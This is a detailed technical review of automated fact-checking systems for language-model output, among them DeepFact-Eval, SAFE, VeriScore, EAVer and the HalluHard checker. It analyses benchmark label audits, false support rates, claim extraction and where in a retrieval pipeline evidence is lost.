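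In three audit rounds, the experts reviewed SmolAgents, then DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1, then DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5. Nobody told them which checker was better, and they were warned in their instructions that both the checker's verdicts and their own could be wrong. Their accuracy on the known-answer claims rose to 80.4%, then about 86%, then 90.9%.

The comparison may be circular, because DeepFact-Eval helped to shape the labels that Huang and colleagues later scored it against, and it scored highest. The experts never saw the reasoning of SAFE, VeriScore, FIRE, Factcheck-GPT or GPT-Researcher, so the output of those checkers could not have changed the labels.

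Experts revised the labels extensively. The number of claims needing expert work fell from 621 in the first labelling to 361, 247 and 182 in the three audits. If the 247 were the claims on which DeepFact-Eval disagreed with the labels at that point, it agreed with the other 374, or 60%. It scores 83% against the final labels. Much of this rise could be legitimate, since the early labels were poor. Some disagreements may also have been about whether a claim was contradicted or inconclusive, a distinction that doesn't affect the score.

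Experiments on other tasks show that people lean towards a model's suggestions. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' average agreement with a language model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% once they could see its suggestions. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 crowd workers on subjective tasks. When the researchers scored a model against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, its F1 on some labels was up to 0.56 higher than against labels from people who had not. The effect may be smaller on DeepFact-Bench, because fact-checking is less subjective than those tasks and the experts had evidence to weigh.

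### What the known-answer claims can show

Rising agreement between a person and a checker doesn't reveal whether the person is learning or just giving in. Known-answer claims can separate the two, because their labels don't depend on the audits. Huang and colleagues published percentages for how the experts' answers changed. The totals match the first audit round, in which the experts reviewed SmolAgents, and converting them to counts gives:

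| | SmolAgents was right | SmolAgents was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Expert was right at first | 64 claims: all stayed right | 23 claims: 19 stayed right, 4 became wrong |
| Expert was wrong at first | 40 claims: 32 became right, 8 stayed wrong | 16 claims: all stayed wrong |

The experts took the checker's correct advice in 32 of 40 cases and resisted its wrong advice in 19 of 23, which is good evidence that they weren't simply deferring to it.

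Auditing is weakest on the 16 claims that both the expert and the checker got wrong, because an audit starts from a disagreement and shared errors usually go unexamined. A later checker can still expose them, and some of these 16 were presumably corrected in the next two rounds. But if DeepFact-Eval and the experts tend to make the same kind of mistake, the final labels will count that mistake as correct.

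Another limitation is that at least 120 of the 143 known-answer claims are unsupported, so someone who rejected every claim would score at least 84%. Part of the rise from 60.8% to 90.9% could therefore come from experts becoming more suspicious in general, without getting better at telling good claims from bad. They would then also wrongly reject more true claims, but this would barely lower their score because so few of the known-answer claims are true.

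Planted errors, such as a swapped citation or an altered number, also differ from many natural ones because they have a definite correction in a specific paper. No paper offers such a correction for the claim that reinforcement learning is the most promising method for construction scheduling, and an expert who is good at finding planted errors may not be good at judging claims like this. There is no independent check on the labels for the other 478 claims.

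About a month after the audits, the experts relabelled claims without known answers and gave the same verdict 92.7% of the time. But they could see all the checkers' verdicts and rationales, so this tests consistency more than accuracy. They also looked at how the known-answer claims had been made and agreed with 142 of the 143 labels (99.3%).

Some evidence for DeepFact-Eval doesn't depend on the revised labels. Huang and colleagues report that no other checker beat it on the known-answer claims. So many of those claims are unsupported that they mainly test whether a checker catches errors, which should suit a strict checker like SAFE. Because no checker beat DeepFact-Eval even on this test, its lead is unlikely to come purely from the audits.

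Results with other language models are also reassuring. DeepFact-Eval scored 81.5% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which comes from another company and played no part in the audits. With the much weaker Qwen3-32B it scored 72.5%, higher than any other checker scored with GPT-4.1. However, these versions follow the same procedure as the audited ones and may find the same documents. Its score of 87.2% with GPT-5 is harder to interpret because that version was the last to influence the labels.

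The rebuilt counts imply 241 unsupported claims, but the description of the test set implies 255. The difference of 14 is close to the 13 known-answer claims that the experts still labeled incorrectly after the last audit. Perhaps Huang and colleagues scored the checkers against the experts' final labels even on the planted errors that the experts had missed. If so, a checker that caught one of those errors was marked wrong. This would change any score by about two percentage points at most.

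### How certain the gap is, and what causes it

Claims from the same report tend to be similarly easy or hard, so 621 claims carry less information than 621 independent ones would. Huang and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole reports. They drew 15 reports at random from the 15, allowing repeats, calculated the difference in accuracy between two checkers, and did this 20,000 times.

DeepFact-Eval led GPT-Researcher by 14.7 points (95% confidence interval 7.4 to 23.3) and SmolAgents by 15.0 points (9.5 to 20.5). Both of these leads are 0.4 points larger than the published accuracies imply. It led FIRE, the best snippet-based checker, by 24.9 points. Huang and colleagues give no interval for that lead, but the interval would have to be very wide to include zero.

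These intervals are probably too narrow. If one expert labelled all three reports in a field, those labels reflect the same habits and blind spots, so the test has closer to five independent units than 15. Resampling also can't detect a bias common to all the labels, such as one from the audits.

We can be fairly confident that DeepFact-Eval was better on these reports, but much less certain why. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap between the two kinds of checker to evidence being spread across documents. But they don't break the results down by how spread out the evidence is, so the benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

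The pattern of errors does fit it. To confirm a claim, a checker may need to find every piece of evidence, while one contrary passage can be enough to refute it. Distributed evidence should therefore lower recall more than it raises false support, and this is how SAFE differs from DeepFact-Eval. The trouble is that several other explanations predict the same thing:

- The combining rule lowers recall for the snippet-based checkers, and DeepFact-Eval didn't go through it.
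- A single passage may settle the claim but be missing from the snippet. Opening the page fixes this even when the evidence is all in one place.
- DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report first, so it may better understand what a sentence refers to.
- It can keep up to 40 sources for a claim, while VeriScore's judge sees at most ten snippets.

GPT-Researcher's results are also inconclusive. Its recall of 98.9% could mean that picking passages from full pages solves the problem of distributed evidence. But a checker that accepts nearly every claim would also have high recall, and GPT-Researcher accepted 78% of the unsupported claims.

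Researchers could test this explanation with the existing data. Each label in DeepFact-Bench has a written rationale, which they could use to sort the supported claims by whether one passage, several passages in one document, or several documents establish them. If distributed evidence is the main cause, SAFE and DeepFact-Eval should do about equally well on the first group and differ more on the other two. The planted errors would allow a smaller version of this test, because correcting the altered gene prevalence takes one number from one source, while correcting the swapped soil studies requires checking two papers.

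### Newer models and newer reports

The July 2026 conference version of the paper reports the same 83.4% for DeepFact-Eval and the same leads over the other checkers, on what it calls a frozen release of the benchmark. As of December 2026, there seem to be no published results on DeepFact-Bench from newer models. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so these scores probably understate what the same designs could do today. It is hard to predict whether a newer model would narrow the gap between the designs. A better judge should help GPT-Researcher reject weak evidence, but it can't recover a passage that a snippet leaves out.

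Huang and colleagues intend to keep revising the labels, mostly with AI checkers instead of the human auditors. They plan to bring the experts back whenever the accumulated changes exceed 5% of the verdicts, or about 31 of the test claims. They ask researchers to state which version of the labels they used, because scores on different versions won't be directly comparable.

The reports in DeepFact-Bench also come from older systems. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examines reports from seven newer ones for "smoothing", in which a report's conclusion is stronger or broader than its sources justify. For each main conclusion, one program searches all the report's cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searches them for qualifications and contrary findings. A language model then scores the conclusion from 1 (no smoothing)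 to 5.

One report concluded that generating images from tokens, the way language models generate text, looks more promising than an approach built on Stable Diffusion, a well-known image generator. The paper on Emu3, a token-based model, partly supports this, because people preferred Emu3's images to those of SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion. But in the same paper, Emu3 scores lower than SDXL on an automatic test. A checker that stopped at the first result would accept the conclusion. Under DeepFact-Bench's rules, the claim would probably be rated inconclusive and so count as unsupported, like an invented statistic, whereas the two can get different ratings on the five-point scale.

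Singha Roy and colleagues treat a conclusion that scores 3 or more as materially misleading. Across four sets of questions, 23% to 32% of the conclusions from GPT Luna 5.6 and GPT Sol 5.6, two OpenAI models with web search, scored that high, compared with 85% to 93% of those from Gemini Deep Research. These figures cover only the main conclusions of each report and depend on a language model's scoring.

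A smoothed conclusion differs slightly from an unsupported claim, but if the share of unsupported claims varies between systems even half as much as the share of smoothed conclusions does, the precision figures from DeepFact-Bench won't carry over from one system to another. With DeepFact-Eval's recall and false support rate, precision would be about 92% on a report where 75% of claims are supported, and about 30% on one where 10% are.

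## How the two compare on other kinds of text

On research reports, the snippet-based checkers rejected many true claims, while GPT-Researcher, which takes passages from full pages, accepted most of the unsupported ones. But snippets don't always make a checker strict. SAFE, which relies on them, is lenient on more ordinary answers from language models.

### SAFE on everyday answers

*FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared several checkers on 400 long answers that GPT-4o and three other models gave to 100 questions. The questions came from five earlier collections and asked for things like biographies, explanations of concepts and advice. Every checker used the same language model.

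In the paper's own checker, FaStFact, a model extracts claims from a long stretch of the answer and labels each one from memory. The program accepts a label if it is definite and the model assigns it a high enough probability. Otherwise, it searches the web for the claim, downloads the full pages and gives the judge the passages that BM25 ranks closest to the claim. The pages averaged 7,054 words, compared with 24 for a snippet. FaStFact draws on full pages but runs only one round of search, so it falls between snippet-based and deep-research checkers.

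Ten annotators corrected FaStFact's claims and verdicts, and the resulting labels gave the answers an average score of 0.792. FaStFact itself gave 0.780, VeriScore 0.899 and SAFE 0.960. The score is a variant of F1@K. It combines P, the share of claims that are supported, with

R = 2 / (1 + e^(γ|S − K|)),

where *S* is the number of supported claims, *K* is the number of claims the annotators found in that answer, and γ is a constant. R is 1 when *S* equals *K* and falls as they move apart.

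A score of 0.960 requires a P of at least about 0.92, because 2P/(P + 1) must equal 0.96 when R is at its maximum of 1. So SAFE must have accepted at least 92% of its claims, while the annotators accepted about 80% of theirs (both calculated from the published figures).

These are different lists of claims, though. In one answer about types of knowledge, Wan and colleagues found faults in 39 of SAFE's 57 claims. Some were trivial or repeated, and such claims can raise P even if the judge makes no mistakes.

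SAFE's score also looks too high for the formula. By the human labels, answers have about three fewer supported claims each than *K*. With P at 0.80, a score of 0.792 requires an R of about 0.78, but SAFE's claim count was off by 14 on average, so its R should have been much lower. Wan and colleagues may have scored the older checkers with the original F1@K, which doesn't penalise extra claims.

FaStFact's close match to the human score is less impressive than it looks, because its errors on different collections largely cancel in the overall average. It scored biographies at 0.677, compared with 0.522 from the human labels, and a collection of open-ended questions at 0.774, compared with 0.889. The average gap across the five collections is 0.073 (calculated from the published scores), six times the overall gap of 0.012. The annotators also started from FaStFact's output, which probably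 pulled their labels towards it. FaStFact apparently settled about 70% of claims without searching, so reading whole pages can't be the main reason for its score.

One of the paper's examples shows what reading a whole page can add. The claim is that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore's snippets gave growth figures for other periods, and it judged the evidence insufficient. FaStFact found a page with a table of yearly sales, which rose from 296.65 million phones in 2010 to 1,423.90 million in 2015. That is an average of about 37% a year (a calculation not in the paper), so the claim is false. Reading the page gave a more useful answer, but the score stayed the same because both verdicts count as unsupported.

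### False support rates and search counts

*EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports errors on individual claims, which are easier to interpret. It tests several older checkers, run with GPT-4.1, on two sets of claims. The first has 22,532 claims from VeriFastScore, a test set released with a faster successor to VeriScore. The second has 6,954 claims from the FaStFact answers, and the paper describes only this set as human-annotated.

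The paper gives false support rates and macro-F1, but not recall. The recall on the human-annotated set can be estimated. If *p* is the share of claims that are supported, *r* is recall, *f* is the false support rate, and *e* = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)f is the share of wrong verdicts, then macro-F1 is the average of

pr / (pr + e/2)  and  (1 − p)(1 − f) / ((1 − p)(1 − f) + e/2).

The last two columns below use this formula with *p* = 0.8, roughly the share in the human labels. Using 0.75 or 0.85 instead changes recall by about three points at most.

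| Checker | Searches per answer | False support, VeriFastScore | False support, human-annotated set | Estimated recall, human-annotated set | Estimated balanced accuracy, human-annotated set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 without search | 0 | 74% | 61% | 96% | 67% |
| SAFE | 107 | 64% | 66% | 88% | 61% |
| VeriScore | 19 | 55% | 50% | 77% | 63% |
| FIRE | 38 | 64% | 48% | 87% | 70% |
| EAVer | 3 | 42% | 36% | 87% | 76% |

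SAFE distinguished supported from unsupported claims about as well here as on research reports (61% versus 60% balanced accuracy), but it accepted far more claims of both kinds. It accepted about 88% of supported claims and 66% of unsupported ones, compared with 41% and 20% on research reports.

EAVer, the paper's own checker, is based on Qwen3-8B, a small model that Zheng and colleagues trained on 1,447 worked examples. Claude Opus 4.8 was given the correct verdicts and wrote the examples. EAVer groups claims about the same person, place or topic. If it is highly confident about every claim in a group, it judges them from memory. Otherwise it searches once for the whole group and writes a one-line memo of the evidence, which it can reuse for later claims. Without the memos, its searches on the human-annotated set rose from 4.1 to 5.7 per answer. SAFE instead searches separately for every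 claim and often finds the same pages again.

EAVer reads short search results rather than whole documents, so it is closer to SAFE than to a deep-research checker. Yet it accepted 36% of the unsupported claims in the human-annotated set, while SAFE accepted 66%. The small model EAVer is built on accepted 90% without search or EAVer's training. Relying on snippets therefore doesn't necessarily make a checker lenient.

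The results for SAFE and FIRE on VeriFastScore look suspiciously similar. Their macro-F1 and extraction scores are the same to two decimal places, and their false support rates differ by only 0.01 points. They may have shared an extraction step, since FIRE has none of its own, but they search in different ways and are unlikely to make the same errors by chance. The human-annotated set, where their results clearly differ, seems safer to use for comparing them.

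### Why SAFE's errors changed direction

Part of the difference comes from a rule used only for the research reports, under which one failed fact fails the whole sentence. If each sentence has three facts and at most one is false, SAFE's results on the reports would be roughly 74% recall and 36% false support when counted fact by fact. Both are closer to the new figures, but 36% is still far below 66%.

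SAFE used GPT-4.1 in both studies, so a different judge model can't explain the rest. The choice of judge could still matter in comparisons with other papers, such as Wei and colleagues' original test of SAFE, which used an older model.

The judge's own beliefs are a more promising explanation. Without any search, GPT-4.1 accepted 61% of the unsupported claims in the human-annotated set, about as many as SAFE did. Many of these claims concern familiar subjects, where a false statement can sound right. If the snippets are inconclusive, the judge may rely on what it already believes. It probably has weaker beliefs about the findings of a recent paper on soil bacteria, so it may be more likely to reject a claim about them for lack of evidence.

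This explanation has been only partly tested. Without search, GPT-4.1 leans towards accepting claims in everyday answers, but this doesn't show that SAFE's judge accepted the same claims for the same reason. Huang and colleagues didn't publish results for GPT-4.1 without search on research reports. Running SAFE's judge with empty search results on both kinds of text would be an easy way to test the explanation further.

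Familiarity can also mislead a checker that does search. EAVer was right on 85.1% of the VeriFastScore claims it was highly confident about, 80.4% of those it had low confidence in, and only 67.3% of those in between. Zheng and colleagues give the example of the claim that Einstein won the Nobel Prize in 1922. He received the 1921 prize in 1922, so a page that mentions both years is easy to misread. Low-confidence claims often contain rare names or technical terms, which make searches more precise.

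Evidence for the everyday claims may be easier to find, which would explain why SAFE's recall is so much higher on them. That wouldn't explain why SAFE also accepts more unsupported claims, unless those claims are harder to recognise as unsupported. The FaStFact answers come from five collections with very different shares of supported claims, so researchers could compare SAFE's errors across them, but the published results for SAFE combine all five.

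#### Extracting and matching claims

The way a study matches claims can also make a checker look lenient. Each checker extracts its own claims, and Zheng and colleagues pair them with the annotated ones by the similarity of their wording, with a minimum of 0.5. Suppose an annotated claim is "Mira founded Acme in 1990", and it is unsupported because the year is wrong. A checker might split it into "Mira founded Acme", which it accepts, and "Acme was founded in 1990", which it rejects. Both verdicts are right. But the similarity measure gives the first part 0.81 and the second 0.69, so the program would probably pair the annotated claim with the first part and record a false support. (The example and its scores are not in the paper.)

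SAFE is vulnerable to this problem because it splits text so finely. Its F1 score for extracting the right claims was only 57% on the human-annotated set, and the false support rate excludes claims without a match. Giving every checker the same list of annotated claims would remove this problem, and the existing data would allow it.

Extraction can also change a claim's meaning. In an example from *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), an answer stated that gold could lose 20–50% of its value or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE left out the condition and extracted only that the price could drop by that much, so evidence about falls in the gold price in general could seem to support the claim.

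When annotators restored the missing context in claims like this one, 24.9% of the repaired claims got a different verdict. Far fewer of these were supported after the repair, and many more were contradicted. Llama 3.3-70B judged the claims from search extracts, so some of the changes may be the model's errors. Liu and colleagues had also picked answers in which missing context was common.

In a more ordinary sample of 451 SAFE claims, 12.7% were incomplete. If about a quarter of those would change verdict when repaired, only about 3% of all claims would change (0.127 × 0.249, calculated from the published figures). Lost context probably makes SAFE somewhat too lenient, but on these numbers it explains little of the difference between the two kinds of text.

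### Checking research answers against full texts

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compares three checkers with human annotators on answers to research questions. The answers had to cite their sources. The checkers and annotators judged whether each reference was genuine and whether it supported the content, so the comparison mainly tests citation checking, not whether the claims are true.

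The paper's own checker is a deep-research checker with a tight limit on what the judge can read:

1. A language model extracts each claim together with its reference.
2. A planning model searches the web for up to five rounds, with five results per round. In each round it can typically choose two web pages and one PDF to open in full. It stops when it thinks it has enough evidence.
3. The program cuts the texts into blocks and uses an embedding model to keep those most relevant to the claim, up to about 1,500 words in total.
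4. The judge decides from these blocks whether the reference is correct and whether it supports the claim. If it can't decide, the claim goes to another language model that can search the web itself.

The checker can therefore open more than a dozen documents for a claim, but its judge usually receives only a few pages of text. The web pages FaStFact downloaded averaged about 7,000 words, so 1,500 words would be about a fifth of one page. As with GPT-Researcher, this selection could leave out a bridge fact even after the checker has opened the right document.

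Two postgraduate students spent around ten hours checking more than 120 atomic claims from ten answers. The table shows the agreement on whether the reference supported the content.

| Comparison | Agreement on content |
|---|---|
| One annotator with the other | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's checker with the annotators | 87.9% |
| OpenAI web-search agent with the annotators | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the annotators | 81.8% |

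The three checkers rank in the order one would expect if reading full texts helps, but the differences are small. The paper doesn't give counts, but its percentages fit 87, 84 and 81 correct verdicts out of 99, so the best checker got six more claims right than the worst. If, for example, the new checker was right on nine claims that SAFE got wrong, and wrong on three that SAFE got right, two equally good checkers would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. The real uncertainty is greater because all the claims come from only ten answers.

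Fan and colleagues looked at the claims where their checker was right about the content and SAFE was wrong. In half of them, SAFE had too little context. One claim was about a review of how leptoquarks, which are hypothetical particles, affect a rare particle decay. SAFE's snippets showed only that the review covered leptoquarks in general, so it rejected the claim. Their checker found the relevant discussion in the full text and accepted it.

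This is the same kind of strictness that SAFE showed on research reports. But we can't tell from agreement rates and one example how many of its errors were wrong rejections.

The other half of the new checker's wins depended on how closely a claim had to follow the source's wording, which the two annotators also disagreed about. In one case the new checker was stricter than the annotators. The claim credited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck with advice on guiding struggling students, and added some sample questions for physics lessons. The checker rejected the claim because the questions weren't in the book, while the web-search agent accepted them as illustrations of the book's advice, a disagreement that more reading would not have resolved.

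### DeepFact-Eval on three older datasets

Huang and colleagues also tested DeepFact-Eval on shorter scientific claims and on ordinary answers from language models. They used three existing datasets:

- SciFact has scientific claims with labels based on the abstracts of papers. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 29 of 188 labels (15%).
- ExpertQA has sentences from answers to experts' questions. Huang and colleagues took 100 that the dataset labels definitely correct and 100 that it labels definitely incorrect. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 90 of the 200 labels (45%).
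- Factcheck-Bench, the dataset published with Factcheck-GPT, has claims from answers to general questions. DeepFact-Eval disagreed with 36 of 200 labels (18%).

The tests left out many uncertain cases. Huang and colleagues dropped the SciFact claims on which the abstract gave no information, the Factcheck-Bench claims marked "not supported", and the ExpertQA sentences with less definite labels. A checker has to handle such cases in practice, and its strictness matters most there.

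Huang and colleagues then examined the disagreements to see which side was right.

On SciFact, they judged that the abstract didn't justify the dataset's label in 12 of the 29 cases. For example, the dataset marked "CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer" as supported. The abstract reported no convincing link for common variants of this gene, but also a rare mutation that appeared to raise the risk. Experts reviewed the other 17 cases without knowing which explanation came from the checker. They couldn't decide on seven, and sided with the checker in four of the remaining ten.

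From this, Huang and colleagues estimate an accuracy of 94.7%, up from 84.6%. They count the checker as right in all 12 cases with mismatched labels and in 40% of the 17 other cases, which include the ones nobody could decide. But a label may still be right even if its abstract doesn't justify it. Adding only the four cases that experts decided in the checker's favour brings its score to 163 of 188, or 87%.

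On ExpertQA, 14 of the 90 disputed sentences, such as a suggestion to narrow down the question, made no checkable claim. Experts relabelled 30 of the other 76 without seeing the dataset's label or the checker's verdict, and agreed with the checker on 28. One sentence labelled correct in the dataset defined in-memory databases as never saving data to disk, though many of them can.

If the same share held for all 76, about 71 of the 200 original labels would be wrong, a high error rate for labels that experts had called definite. The labels may be that poor, but the people relabelling them could use search engines and language models, so they may have relied on the same pages as the checker or made similar mistakes.

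The DeepFact paper attributes 32 of the 36 disputes on Factcheck-Bench to problems with the labels, based on its authors' own review. It reports an accuracy of 93.0% after this review, but crediting the checker for all 32 would give 98%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, though the lower figure may leave out ambiguous claims, such as one calling China's Olympic success "remarkable".

#### Why reviewing only the disagreements favours the checker

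Reviewing only the claims on which a checker and the dataset disagree can raise the checker's score but never lower it, because errors the two share go unexamined, as in the DeepFact-Bench audits.

Suppose a checker is right on 170 of 200 claims and the dataset's labels are right on 180. If they share 12 errors, they agree on 174 claims and disagree on 26. A perfect review of the 26 would find the checker right on eight. Counting the agreements as correct, its score would be 182, or 91%, although its true accuracy is 85%. If they shared only three errors, as expected if their errors were independent, the score would be 86.5%. These invented numbers illustrate that the bias depends mainly on how many errors the checker and the labels share. Reviewing a random sample of the claims on which they agree would provide an estimate of this bias.

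Huang and colleagues ran no snippet-based checker on these samples, so the results are weak evidence of which kind of checker is better on such text. They also don't report how many of the disputed verdicts were acceptances and how many were rejections, so readers can't tell whether DeepFact-Eval is stricter or more lenient on these samples than on research reports.

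## Finding which step of a check failed

A wrong verdict can come from a search that missed the evidence or from a judge that misread it. More searching might fix the first problem but not the second. Both count as errors in an accuracy score, so a developer can't tell from the score which problem to work on.

In a FEVER example from Pavlíček and colleagues, the claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found the Wikipedia sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. In its written reasoning, the judge concluded that the claim was refuted, and it marked the sentence as refuting evidence. But it wrote "supported" in the verdict field. The program requires a supporting passage for that verdict, so it changed the answer to "not enough information".

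The search found the right sentence, although the final answer makes it look as if the search failed. A second search would have added nothing. The program correctly detected the contradiction but reached the wrong verdict because it didn't rely on the judge's assessment of the passage.

### Tracing the evidence

A developer who knows what evidence a claim needs can look for the error by asking these questions in order:

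1. Was the evidence in the collection?
2. Did the search find it?
3. Did it reach the judge? A program may find a passage but leave it out of the limited set it passes on.
4. Did the judge read it correctly?
5. Did a later rule change the judge's verdict?

This requires keeping a record of the search results, the passages given to the judge, and the verdict before and after any rules.

A checker that opens whole pages can lose evidence at more points between the second and third questions. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) describes an experiment that separates some of these points. In the first condition, the right page is the top search result, but the agent sees only its title and a 500-character preview and has to decide whether to open it. In the second, the decisive passage is put directly into the model's input. If an agent did much better in the second condition,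 one likely reason would be that it often fails to open the right page. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) studies agents that answer before reading what they have retrieved, and proposes a rule that blocks an answer until the agent has read some of it.

A trace shows where the check lost the known evidence. That loss may not explain a wrong verdict, since other evidence could have been enough to reach the right one. A correct verdict also doesn't prove that the search worked. The best system that Thorne and colleagues tested on FEVER in 2018 gave the right verdict for 50.91% of claims, but for only 31.87% when it also had to find the right evidence.

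### The same claims in small and large collections

Pavlíček and colleagues traced 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from FEVER 2.0, and 100 from AVeriTeC. The FEVER 2.0 claims were written to be difficult for checkers. One small open model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, both controlled the searches and acted as the judge.

They checked every claim under two conditions. In the first, the checker searched a small store of evidence that annotators had selected. The store had 46 passages for FEVER and 52 for FEVER 2.0, and each AVeriTeC claim had its own store of one to ten annotated answers. Almost any search of such small stores would succeed, so most errors had to come from later steps. In the second condition, the checker searched 20.8 million Wikipedia passages or, for AVeriTeC, a large archive of web pages collected for each claim.

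They compared five search procedures:

- Single search: the program searches once, using the claim as the query.
- Gate: the model looks at the evidence and decides whether to search again, for up to three rounds.
- Question ledger: the model writes up to three questions about the claim, searches for each, and follows up on any that remain open.
- Dependency controller: the model plans up to four linked steps and uses each answer in the next query. This is the procedure designed for bridge facts.
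- Tool agent: the model chooses its own actions, with up to six searches.

The judge read at most eight passages under every procedure, totaling no more than 16,000 characters. The table shows accuracy in the small stores and then in the full collections.

| Procedure | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim, small stores | Model calls per claim, full collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
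| Single search | 81.0% → 62.0% | 74.2% → 57.0% | 65.0% → 36.0% | 1.0–1.1 | 1.0–1.1 |
| Gate | 81.0% → 65.0% | 68.8% → 55.9% | 65.0% → 34.0% | 2.1–2.5 | 2.3–2.7 |
| Question ledger | 81.0% → 63.0% | 69.9% → 57.0% | 64.0% → 37.0% | 4.4–4.6 | 4.6 |
| Dependency controller | 67.0% → not run | 51.6% → not run | 45.0% → not run | 7.9–9.8 | Not run |
| Tool agent | 80.0% → 66.0% | 66.7% → 51.6% | 65.0% → 42.0% | 4.3–7.2 | 7.7–10.9 |

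In the small stores, a single search gave the judge complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The other procedures used about two to nine times as many model calls with no consistent gain in accuracy, which is unsurprising because there was almost no evidence left to find. For 273 of the 293 claims, the gate sent the judge exactly the same request as the single search.

The dependency controller did much worse, but this is weak evidence against the idea behind it, because each step required a correctly formatted reply and the small model often failed to produce one. Pavlíček and colleagues counted those claims as errors even though the judge still gave a verdict.

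### Errors after the search had succeeded

The small stores are more useful for showing what goes wrong after the search. With a single search, the checker made 62 errors on the 228 claims that had evidence, and in 56 of those errors the judge had been given complete evidence.

For 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, the checker's final answer was "not enough information". The judge had complete evidence for 33 of them, so the errors on those claims came from the judging step, though the final answers alone might suggest that the checker needed to search more.

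In 15 of those 33 cases, the judge itself answered "not enough information". In the other 18, it gave a different verdict and a rule changed it. Going by the annotators' labels, eight of those 18 verdicts were already wrong before the rule changed them, as in the Labor Day case. The judge was therefore wrong in 23 of the 33 cases, and a rule changed a correct verdict in the other ten (calculated from the published list of cases).

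A single rule was responsible for seven of those ten. It was meant to check whether the evidence for a claim about what somebody said established the speaker, the statement and the date. Words such as "said", "declared" and "states" triggered it, so it also ran on the claim that 35% of revenue in Nigeria "goes to states", where "states" is a noun. The rules lowered the number of correct verdicts on AVeriTeC from 71 to 65. Across all 293 claims, the number fell only from 220 to 215, partly because the rules also corrected five wrong verdicts.

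Some of the judge's abstentions are defensible. It did not treat a passage describing *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. The annotators did, though a film can be both. In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence showed that a story came from a satirical or fabricated source. The annotators counted this as refutation, but the judge abstained because the evidence did not address the event itself. In another case, however, the judge failed to divide two numbers to check a percentage. Claude, Anthropic's language model, proposed these explanations after reading the judge's replies, and no independent annotators validated them.

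Other models made similar errors. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models from eight families the same passages for each claim. Each model answered "not enough information" for between 17 and 82 of the 215 claims labelled supported or refuted. The 9-billion-parameter model from the main experiment did so least often. The researchers didn't check whether the passages contained complete evidence, so some of these answers may have been correct.

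The Labor Day contradiction also appeared in eight of the ten models. In 27 cases, the verdict contradicted all the passages the judge had assessed with confidence. Following the passages would have given the correct answer in 19 of those cases.

### What changed in the full collections

Accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 points when the checker had to search the full collections. The table shows the first step at which the annotated evidence was lost.

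| Errors on claims with annotated evidence, single search | Small stores | Full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| Found, but not passed to the judge | 2 | 3 |
| Program failure | 4 | 2 |
| Complete evidence reached the judge, but the verdict was wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The 20 in the last row may be too high. For AVeriTeC in the full collections, "complete" means only that the judge received some passage from every page the annotators had cited, even if it was the wrong passage.

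All 37 errors in the first row are AVeriTeC claims for which the archive lacked at least one cited page, so no search could have found all the cited pages. But missing pages don't explain the whole loss. Among the 39 claims with every cited page in the archive, correct verdicts fell from 26 to 13. The judge received passages from all the cited pages for only six of the 39, so search was also a weakness.

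On Wikipedia, by contrast, the entire net loss with a single search came from the 65 claims that annotators had labelled "not enough information". The checker got 49 of these right in the small stores and 14 in the full collection (both totals are calculated from the published counts). Of the 128 claims that had evidence, it got 101 right in both settings.

For 39 of the 65 claims, the small store held nothing on the subject, so the lack of evidence was obvious. The full collection has many related pages, and the judge usually gave a definite verdict after reading some of them. It seems to have accepted pages as evidence merely because they were on the right topic. Some of the verdicts may have been justified and the labels wrong, but nobody checked.

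### How a new passage can push out an old one

Finding more passages doesn't always give the judge better evidence, because the program picks the judge's passages afresh after each round:

E_t = select(c, U_t; B)

Here *c* is the original claim, U_t is everything found by round *t*, *B* is the limit on what the judge can read, and E_t is the set it would read. U_t can only grow, but E_t can't grow past *B*.

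Take the claim that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. Suppose the passage giving Los Angeles County's population rank is eighth on the list after the first search, so it just makes the cut. A second search finds three more passages about the riots. They resemble the claim more closely, so they move above it, and the population passage drops to eleventh. The judge now has more information about the riots but can no longer verify the claim. (The rankings are invented.)

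A program could protect passages that form a chain, as the dependency controller does, or give the judge more passages. Eight short passages is a very tight limit for a current model.

It is unclear how often displacement happens. In the full Wikipedia collection, the question ledger gave the judge complete evidence for five claims where the single search had not, but lost it for two others. The tool agent came across complete evidence for 98 Wikipedia claims but passed it on for only 85. Those losses came from the agent's own choice of final passages rather than from the ranking. Neither effect is large enough to explain the overall fall in accuracy.

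### Whether more searching helps

For 19 Wikipedia claims, a single search failed to return complete evidence even though the full collection contained it, so the other procedures had room to improve. None of them recovered more than a small part of the lost accuracy. The gate and the ledger scored within three points of the single search on every dataset. The tool agent scored four points higher than the single search on FEVER, six higher on AVeriTeC and five lower on FEVER 2.0, but the confidence intervals for all three differences include zero.

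Small differences here are unreliable because the model sometimes gave different verdicts to the same request. Repeating the single search in the full collections changed its accuracy by two to five points. When Pavlíček and colleagues later reran the comparison in a way that reduced this variation, the gate gained one to four points but used more than twice as many model calls.

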